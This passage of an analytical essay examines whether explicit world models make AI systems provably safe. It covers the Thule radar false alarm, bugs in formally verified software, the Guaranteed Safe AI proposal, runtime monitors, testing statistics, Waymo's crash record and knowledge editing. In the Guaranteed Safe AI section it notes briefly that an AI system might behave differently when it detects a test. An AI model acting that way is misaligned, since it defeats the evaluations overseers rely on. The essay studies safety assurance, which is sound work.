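In a second set of tasks, the language models had to predict how a world would change, without feedback along the way. They scored between 0.24 and 0.72 on an F1 measure of which values changed and what they changed to when the rules were spelled out. No model scored above 0.15 when given only a general description of the processes. The benchmark's engine computes the correct answers by running the rules as code. It therefore seems much safer to have a program calculate the consequences than to let the language model predict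 them, even when the model has a complete set of rules.

### What people still supply

In 2020, Marcus knew of no system that adequately inferred explicit models from text or video. Language models now come close to doing this for board games with a written rulebook, and they need far less experience than MuZero did. A programmer can also edit the resulting rules directly, as in Stockfish.

The results also support part of Marcus's first premise. Gemini could write a program that implemented the rules of Connect Four perfectly, but it lost all 200 games to a planner that used such a program. Knowledge of the rules was more useful in a form that software could run. The results therefore show that someone can accept the need for explicit models without accepting that people must write them. They don't show that dependable inference always requires an explicit model, since a stronger language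 model might play well without one.

People still do much of the work, though. For the DeepMind system, they supplied the rules, the list of functions to write, and game records already divided into states and actions, so the system didn't have to learn from camera images that a board has columns. This is much easier than learning causal variables from pixels, and closer to what Cyc's staff did when they turned English sentences into logic.

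Reading the program makes some errors easier to find than others. Anyone who knows the bidding game could notice the extra bids in Claude's model. But nothing in the faulty chess programs shows where the rule about move 100 should be, so a reader would have to know the rule already to see that it is missing.

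## What a proof about an explicit model says about the world

Suppose somebody used the faulty chess program, which lacks the rule about move 100, to prove that a certain strategy never loses. The proof could be flawless, and a player who followed the strategy could still lose a real game. Any proof that a system is safe has this limitation, because it applies only to a model. To claim that the system is safe on a road or in a hospital, somebody also has to show that the model matches the road or hospital.

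Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system is correct given the model, from model validation, which checks that the model matches the part of the world it stands for. Logic can settle verification, but validation takes evidence about the world, and being able to read the model doesn't supply that evidence.

### The moon over Greenland

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, wrote the classic paper on this gap, *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. His main example is the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which detected the rising moon on 5 October 1960 and reported it as a large Soviet missile attack.

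The US Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS* records that the radar had been in service for only a few days. The moon set off a level-five alarm, then the highest level, at the command centre in Colorado. According to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the system reported a 99.9 percent certainty of attack. The staff treated it as a false alarm because the system never predicted where any missiles would land. Smith adds that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. Wright notes that accounts differ on whether the staff stayed calm or nearly panicked.

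The program did what its designers intended, but their model of what might appear over the horizon didn't include the moon. Smith argues that a proof of correctness probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, because people base both the program and its specification (the formal description of what it should do) on the same model, so both would leave out the moon.

Engineers soon found a way to keep echoes from the moon out of the computer. The next false alarms came from vehicles driving near the radar's reflectors and from equipment that technicians used to test the receivers. Later ones came from satellites and their fragments. Each cause needed its own fix. This is an example of the qualification problem, since nobody could have listed every exception in advance.

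Smith pictures a model standing between a program and the world. A proof of correctness concerns only the relation between program and model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call it a proof of "relative consistency", because it shows that two formal descriptions agree. In one of his examples, a program has to find two numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. That satisfies the specification, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer rules out the number 1, the program can return −1 and −14. According to Smith, simulations don't help with the relation between model and world either, because programmers build them from the same model.

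Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument in *Program verification* (1988). He accepts that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but denies that they can do so for a program that causes things to happen in a physical machine. He concludes that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". A furious letter to the journal, printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*, replied that he had misrepresented the purpose of verification, which was never to provide an absolute guarantee. That reply seems fair to the people who verify programs, but it leaves open how much of a guarantee remains once we allow for errors in the model.

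### How errors in a model add up

We can calculate this in a simple case, where a model gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. We can measure the model's error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states. If a robot arm succeeds 70 percent of the time in the model and 68 percent of the time in reality, the distance is 0.02. Let ε be the largest such distance for any state and action, and let H be the number of steps the system takes.

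Now imagine running the model and the world side by side, with the same system making the decisions in both. As long as they are in the same state, we can pair up their random outcomes so that they move to different states with a probability of at most ε. The chance that they separate at some point during H steps is therefore at most H × ε. If they never separate, a bad event happens in both or in neither. So:

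`P(bad event in the world) ≤ P(bad event in the model) + H × ε`

Suppose somebody proves that the risk in the model is one in a million, and the system takes 1,000 steps.

| Largest error per step (ε) | H × ε | Risk that the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001 | 2 in a million |

In the first row, an error that most engineers would consider tiny weakens the guarantee from a risk of one in a million to a risk of about one in ten. Better mathematics wouldn't help, because the guarantee would still be about one in ten even if the risk in the model were zero.

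The bound assumes the worst case, in which every departure from the model leads to disaster. Many departures would be harmless, so the true risk may be far lower, but claiming a lower risk requires knowing more about the model's errors.

The bound also requires the model's error to stay within ε in every state the system might reach, so a low average error on ordinary data can't be substituted for ε. The radar's model may have been excellent on most nights, but its error was close to 1 when the moon came up.

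### Bugs in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) checked how often a correct proof rests on a wrong assumption. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The developers had proved important parts of these programs correct, and a computer had checked every step of the proofs. In more than eight months of reading and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs.

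| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connection between the verified code and the network, disk or memory | 11 | The program assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the theorem prover had crashed |

All 11 bugs in the first row, 69 percent of the total, came from false assumptions in the verified code about its surroundings. Chapar's proof, for instance, was correct for a reliable network, but the program sent its updates by a method that can lose a message or deliver it twice. When an old update arrived a second time, it overwrote a newer one, so a user could see the reply to a request without seeing the request.

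One of Verdi's bugs fits Fetzer's argument well. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server had to list the requests it had missed. The function that did this came from verified code, but the proof didn't cover memory limits, and the function used up the computer's stack memory and crashed.

The specification can also omit something that users rely on. IronFleet's server ignores repeated requests, so a command sent twice is carried out once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug.

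Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The researchers looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the complex rules by which the servers agree with one another, and found none. In one year of bug reports for four widely used programs without proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because the verified programs were smaller research prototypes and the researchers looked for bugs in them in a different way.

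They also made the remaining bugs easier to find. The specification and the connecting code were typically only a few hundred lines, out of tens of thousands in each system. The researchers' tests for these parts and the verification tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in the connecting code.

This is a favourable case for explicit models, though, because people designed the networks and disks and documented at least some of their behaviour. A programmer can look up whether a message can arrive twice, but no such documentation covers everything that might happen to a patient.

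### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan to use such proofs for AI. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Dalrymple was then directing a research programme on the same idea, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The paper argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a rare failure and the system might behave differently when it detects a test.

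"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes three components in addition to the AI system. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that a car's chance of hitting a pedestrian must stay below a set limit. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. The AI system itself can remain a neural network that people can't interpret, since the verifier only has to show that the system or its output meets the specification.

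Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if somebody managed to build them:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested by whether it finds established human-made models credible |
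| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that somebody has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Levels 0 and 5 both have no world model, for opposite reasons. A proof that a program never prescribes more than a set dose can be at level 5, because it concerns only the program's output. But a proof that the dose won't harm the patient needs a model of the patient, because harm depends on what happens after the output.

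The authors accept that people can't write sufficiently accurate models of the economy or of human users entirely by hand. They suggest, among other things, having language models write the world models as programs, which could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4. The generated models that Djaffal and colleagues tested nearly always ran but seldom matched the reference exactly, so the human auditors at level 3 would probably have many errors to find.

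The proposal also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters for the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. This can stop errors from building up over H steps. Suppose tests show that a car needs between 35 and 50 metres to stop. The model can allow any distance from 30 to 60 metres, instead of assigning a probability to each, and the verifier has to prove that the car is safe for all of them. Small errors in the engineers' estimate then don't matter, because the proof fails only if the car needs more than 60 metres. The disadvantage is that the car has to leave bigger gaps than it usually needs.

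### Whether anyone can build the models

Smith wrote in 1985 that very little can be proved about how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that anyone can build a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour, and point out that such a model would amount to a human-level AI. They would instead specify a set of things a person might do and prove safety for each of them, as they might do with the braking distance.

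This could work at a road junction. A pedestrian may step out at any moment but can't run at 60 kilometres an hour, so a cautious car can still get through. It looks much less promising for a chatbot, because a person might do almost anything with a piece of advice, and a verifier that has to allow for every possibility could prove very little. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that a specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

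Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical laws wouldn't tell us whether a molecule is poisonous. That also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

They give three replies to the general objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is certain to be safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this is about 90.5 percent, close to the result of the H × ε bound. The reply is correct, but that guarantee is too weak to certify an aircraft. Calculating it also requires knowing ε, and the designers of the radar could not have estimated the probability of a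 problem they hadn't thought of.

Their second reply is that an AI system can only be seriously dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about agents with long goals gives this some support, but it guarantees little about rare events, which are the main concern of a safety proof. An AI system also needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to rule out every serious failure in advance. So a system could become dangerous before anyone has a model good enough to prove it safe.

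Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model simply makes them explicit. I think this is the strongest of the three. A company that releases a chatbot after six months of testing assumes that users will behave roughly as its testers did. That assumption can be just as wrong as one in a world model, and it is easier to overlook.

### Checking the assumptions

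Engineers can test an explicit assumption on its own. If a proof assumes that a car stops within 60 metres, they can measure its stopping distance on a track, on wet surfaces, with worn tyres or with a full load. If the result is 70 metres, they know which premise to change and which proofs to redo. A network that drives well in tests also relies on the car stopping within some distance, but its developers may not know what that distance is.

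Engineers can also check assumptions while a system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues want engineers to be able to monitor the relevant parts of a world model this way. ModelPlex, a method by the computer scientists Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, generates such checks from the model used in the proof. After each step, the check compares what happened with what the model allows. If the car has slowed less than the model requires, the proof no longer applies, and the car switches to a fallback such as an emergency stop.

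This can improve the guarantee considerably. Suppose that all of a model's errors are events it rules out completely, like a car that doesn't slow down when it brakes. If a monitor catches 99 percent of these events in time for a safe fallback, the 0.1 in the first row of the earlier table falls to 0.001. Errors in probabilities are harder to catch. If something happens twice in a thousand steps and the model predicts a rate of one in a thousand, no single event reveals the error.

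The fallback needs its own proof, with its own assumptions. An emergency stop doesn't help a car that is already sliding on ice, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. A monitor is also limited to what its sensors can measure.

The staff in Colorado in effect made such a check by hand. If missiles had been on their way, the system should have predicted where they would land, and it didn't. The staff could see that something was wrong with the explanation they had been given without having thought of the moon. A good monitor can do the same, since it only has to notice that the model has failed, not find out why.

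### Keeping several models

Another option is to keep many candidate models and weight each by how well it explains the data, as Bayesian methods do. Doing this exactly takes far too much computation, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that neural networks can learn to approximate it. Bengio has set out this approach at greater length.

A system that keeps several models can act on the ones that predict more risk. Suppose a hospital's program must decide whether to prescribe a drug, and it has two models of how the drug works. The first, with a weight of 95 percent, puts the risk of a severe reaction at 1 in 10,000. The second, with a weight of 5 percent, puts it at 1 in 10. The weighted average is about 1 in 200, so a program that accepts any average risk below 1 in 100 would prescribe the drug. A more cautious program could require every model with a weight of at least 1 percent to predict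 a risk below 1 in 100. This program would not prescribe the drug, but it could recommend a blood test that shows which model is right for this patient.

The cautious rule protects the patient if the second model is correct, even though the program assigns that a low probability. But somebody has to choose the cut-off. If it is too low, some far-fetched model will nearly always predict a disaster, and the program will hardly ever prescribe anything. The rule also fails if all the candidates share a mistake. For example, a hundred models of the sky over Greenland would all have indicated an attack if none of them had included the moon.

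### Whether the burden gets smaller

For the three server programs, the proofs seem to have removed the errors from the most complicated part and left mostly a short list of questions about networks, disks and memory that ordinary tests could answer. Critics would therefore be wrong to say that these proofs only moved the problem from the system to its model. A car's brakes are similar, because engineers can measure them and they change slowly enough for the measurements to stay useful.

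The gain is much smaller when the model has to cover whatever people might do with an AI system's advice. Someone can still write down the assumptions, but there are too many to test and no clear point at which the list is complete. A proof may then do more harm than good if it makes people stop looking for problems. Smith considered a proof "at best added insurance" on top of experience with the program in actual use, and that still seems right for these systems.

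Developers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by proving a narrower claim. It would take an enormous model to show that an AI system will never harm anyone, but a fairly small one to show that it can't open a particular valve without a human operator's approval. The narrower claim still depends on assumptions about the wiring and the software, but an engineer can check them.

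## What can be claimed about a system whose model was learned

When nobody can read a system's world model, engineers can't check its assumptions one at a time, as they can with a car's braking distance. They can still run the system and count its failures, but a convincing count takes far more runs than most people expect.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, we set this chance to 5 percent:

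`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n`

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, we can claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time. To claim less than one failure in a million with the same confidence, we need about three million trials without a failure, or 4.7 million if one trial fails. These claims cover only the conditions tested. Some of the taxi networks, for example, failed more often when they had to take detours.

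*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this kind of reasoning to aircraft. If a system should fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would have to wait about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. The wait is shorter for a system that rarely has to act. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could cover the same 10¹⁰ hours of operation in about 16 months. But they also have to know whether each answer was right, which may take weeks for a drug prescription.

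Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of another t clean hours is:

`t₀ / (t₀ + t)`

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can be 99 percent sure that the next 10 hours will be failure-free, but only 50 percent sure about the next 1,000. The chance of another million hours without a failure is about one in a thousand. To be more confident, the observer needs other evidence, such as the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini think such evidence usually adds little, partly because nobody knows how to measure how similar two programs are.

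A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program as much as the old one. The problem seems worse for networks, since retraining can change every parameter at once.

A backup system helps less when it finds the same cases hard as the first system. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 cases, independently of each other, they fail together once in a million. But suppose all the failures come from the hardest 1 percent of cases, where each system independently fails a tenth of the time. Each still fails once in 1,000 cases overall, but they fail together once in 10,000. Two networks trained on the same data may well find the same cases hard.

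Both papers are about conventional software, which people wrote and could read, so the limits of testing apply to explicit models too. Being able to read a model helps only if somebody reads it to get other evidence, such as a proof.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the largest body of evidence on a system that relies heavily on learned models. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test drives alone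 couldn't demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, accumulated most of its miles by carrying passengers. According to its *Safety Impact* data hub, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

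| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, assuming the human rate is exact. The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would be expected to have 58. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Its total is close to 275 million miles, but the 3/n rule applies only if there have been no deaths, and Waymo advises against using a national average as the baseline for city streets.

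Waymo instead bases its human benchmark on police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. These choices matter a lot because the calculated reduction in injuries depends on the human rate. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles because the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, respectively.

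Waymo produced this comparison itself, but it publishes the data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. One of these papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found the largest total reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent).

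An independent study found a similar but smaller effect. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Using crash reports from 2021 to 2024, the institute counted 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, including only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. TechSpot gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. Treating the 64 crashes as a random count gives an interval of about 60 to 76 percent for the reduction. The reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81 percent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

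This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate, but it isn't evidence about driverless cars in general. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track, and estimated that it crashed about 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

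### School buses and flooded roads

A good average can also hide a specific fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes how Waymo's cars, in certain circumstances, stopped for a school bus but then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and said that its cars now handled school buses better than people do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the changes. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating other incidents from January 2026. A car that passes a school bus usually hits nobody, so this fault would hardly show up in crash rates.

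In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road in Texas. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the cars may slow down but not stop when they detect flooding on faster roads. While Waymo worked on a permanent solution, it changed the cars' maps and added weather-related limits on where they could drive, according to NHTSA's recall report (2026). These interim changes didn't depend on retraining a network.

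Those maps and limits are explicit, but other parts of the system are learned. Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs driving actions and predictions of what other road users will do. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) explains that the system's components exchange learned lists of numbers, but the system also produces structured descriptions of objects and roads, which it uses for safety checks while driving. So part of the car's world model is explicit even though a network fills it in. A separate onboard layer checks the paths that the learned model proposes. Notes by bengravell include a guess that this layer isn't learned. Staff can also send a car extra information remotely when it meets an unusual situation.

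The crash record is therefore evidence about the whole combination, and neither Marcus nor Sutton can claim it for his side. Nobody seems to have published crash rates for the same cars without the explicit parts. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI alone isn't enough and that relying on a single end-to-end network is risky. He may be right, but his competitors use that approach, so he has a commercial interest in criticizing it.

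The record provides some evidence about distribution shift. In Atlanta, where the service is newer and the road layouts are different, Waymo's injury rate is 87 percent below the human rate. But none of the five areas gets much snow, so the record supports no claim about driving in snow. The record also pools many versions of the software, so it supports a claim about the latest version only if Waymo's checks before each release catch new faults.

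### Longer tasks and fewer failures

For language models, capability and reliability can come apart in a way that one headline number hides. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates two time horizons for the same model. The 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the length it completes four times out of five. Both come from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures, which we can write as:

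`chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)`

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Two invented models show why the second horizon is useful:

| | Model A (b = 1) | Model B (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 60 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Failures on one-minute tasks | 1.6% | 6.1% |

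Model B's 50% horizon is four times as long, but the model is no better at 15-minute tasks and fails more often at very short ones.

If the curve keeps its shape, failures become less frequent as the horizon grows, but slowly. Each time model A's horizon doubles, its failure rate on one-minute tasks roughly halves. A failure rate of one in a million would require a horizon of a million minutes, which is more than eight working years.

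Even an 80 percent success rate is far too low for most safety claims, and a curve fitted to a limited set of tasks is a poor guide to rare failures. Errors in the tasks also matter more when the required success rate is high. If such errors make 2 percent of the tasks impossible, no model can score 99 percent. The tasks are mostly about software, so neither horizon is strong evidence about other work.

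### Proofs from an understanding of the network

Someone who understands how a network works might be able to prove something about it without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. If each number can take 64 values, there are about 17 million lists of four numbers, which a computer can check one by one, but about 10³⁶ lists of 20, far too many to check.

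A proof can avoid most of this work if the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. In outline, the proof has to show how much more strongly the network attends to each number than to every smaller one, and that the copied number outweighs everything else in the output. This requires comparing only 2,016 pairs of different numbers. The proof then guarantees a minimum accuracy.

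Unlike a probe's score, the method also tests the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a faithful account of the mechanism leads to a shorter proof and a tighter bound. If the explanation were wrong, the proof would guarantee very little.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". Suppose the right answer leads the others by 3 points, and 100 leftover terms can each shift the result by up to 0.05 in either direction. These shifts would mostly cancel out, so their total would seldom exceed 1. But a proof has to allow for all of them shifting the result the same way, for a total of 5, which is more than the lead. Larger networks have many more such terms. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases, but that would give up the main advantage of a proof over testing.

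Their networks had a single layer and lacked some standard parts of a transformer, whereas even Othello-GPT has eight layers. "Evaluating Explanations" lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), but nobody seems to have published such a proof for a language model in everyday use. A proof for a larger network would also need an exact specification of what the network should do, which is easy to write for finding the largest number but which nobody has for giving good medical advice.

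### Correcting one fact

Marcus wants people to be able to correct a model as well as read it. If Mr Thompson, the character in his example, moves from Leeds to Lyon, somebody can update a database by changing the entry for his city. His place of birth stays the same, and if the database looks up his country from a separate list of cities, it will now place him in France.

Researchers can try to make the same correction in a language model by changing some of its parameters. This is called knowledge editing and, unlike an activation edit, it makes a lasting change. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether related facts change too. The leading methods often failed to update related facts consistently. An edited model might correctly answer that Mr Thompson lives in Lyon but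 still place him in England.

Edits can also change facts they shouldn't. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces this mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations, which don't always match the connections a person would expect. An engineer therefore can't list in advance which answers an edit might affect.

These results are from older models and methods, but researchers are still working on the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites ChainEdit, a 2025 method that uses logical rules to carry an edit through to related facts, and a 2026 paper by Baser and colleagues on predicting ripple effects from how entangled a model's representations are. If models turn out to need explicit logical rules to stay consistent, that would support Marcus.

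A database can also become inconsistent after an edit. If it stores Mr Thompson's country in a separate field, whoever changes his city has to remember to update the country too, just as the author of a blocks world has to remember which blocks become clear. But an engineer can find every field and rule in the database that depends on his city. After editing a network, the engineer has to test it again, and the 3/n rule applies to the new tests.

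### Which evidence supports which claim

| Evidence | Average success on familiar cases | Success under distribution shift | Bound on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| n clean trials | Yes, with failures below about 3/n | Only for shifts included in the trials | No |
| Waymo's crash record | Yes, for its service areas | In part, as in Atlanta | No |
| 80% time horizon | Yes, for tasks like those in the test | Very little | No |
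| Proof from a network's mechanism | Yes, for very small networks | Only for inputs the proof covers | Only if the proven accuracy is 100% |
| Ordinary code that checks every output | No | Yes, for the outputs it blocks | Yes, for the outputs it blocks |

The condition in the fourth row matters because a network proven to be 95 percent accurate over all possible lists can still fail on every list of a particular kind.

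Of the methods in the table, only checking outputs with ordinary code gives a worst-case bound for a large network. AlphaZero does this when it filters out illegal moves. However, the code can block only what its programmers know how to define.
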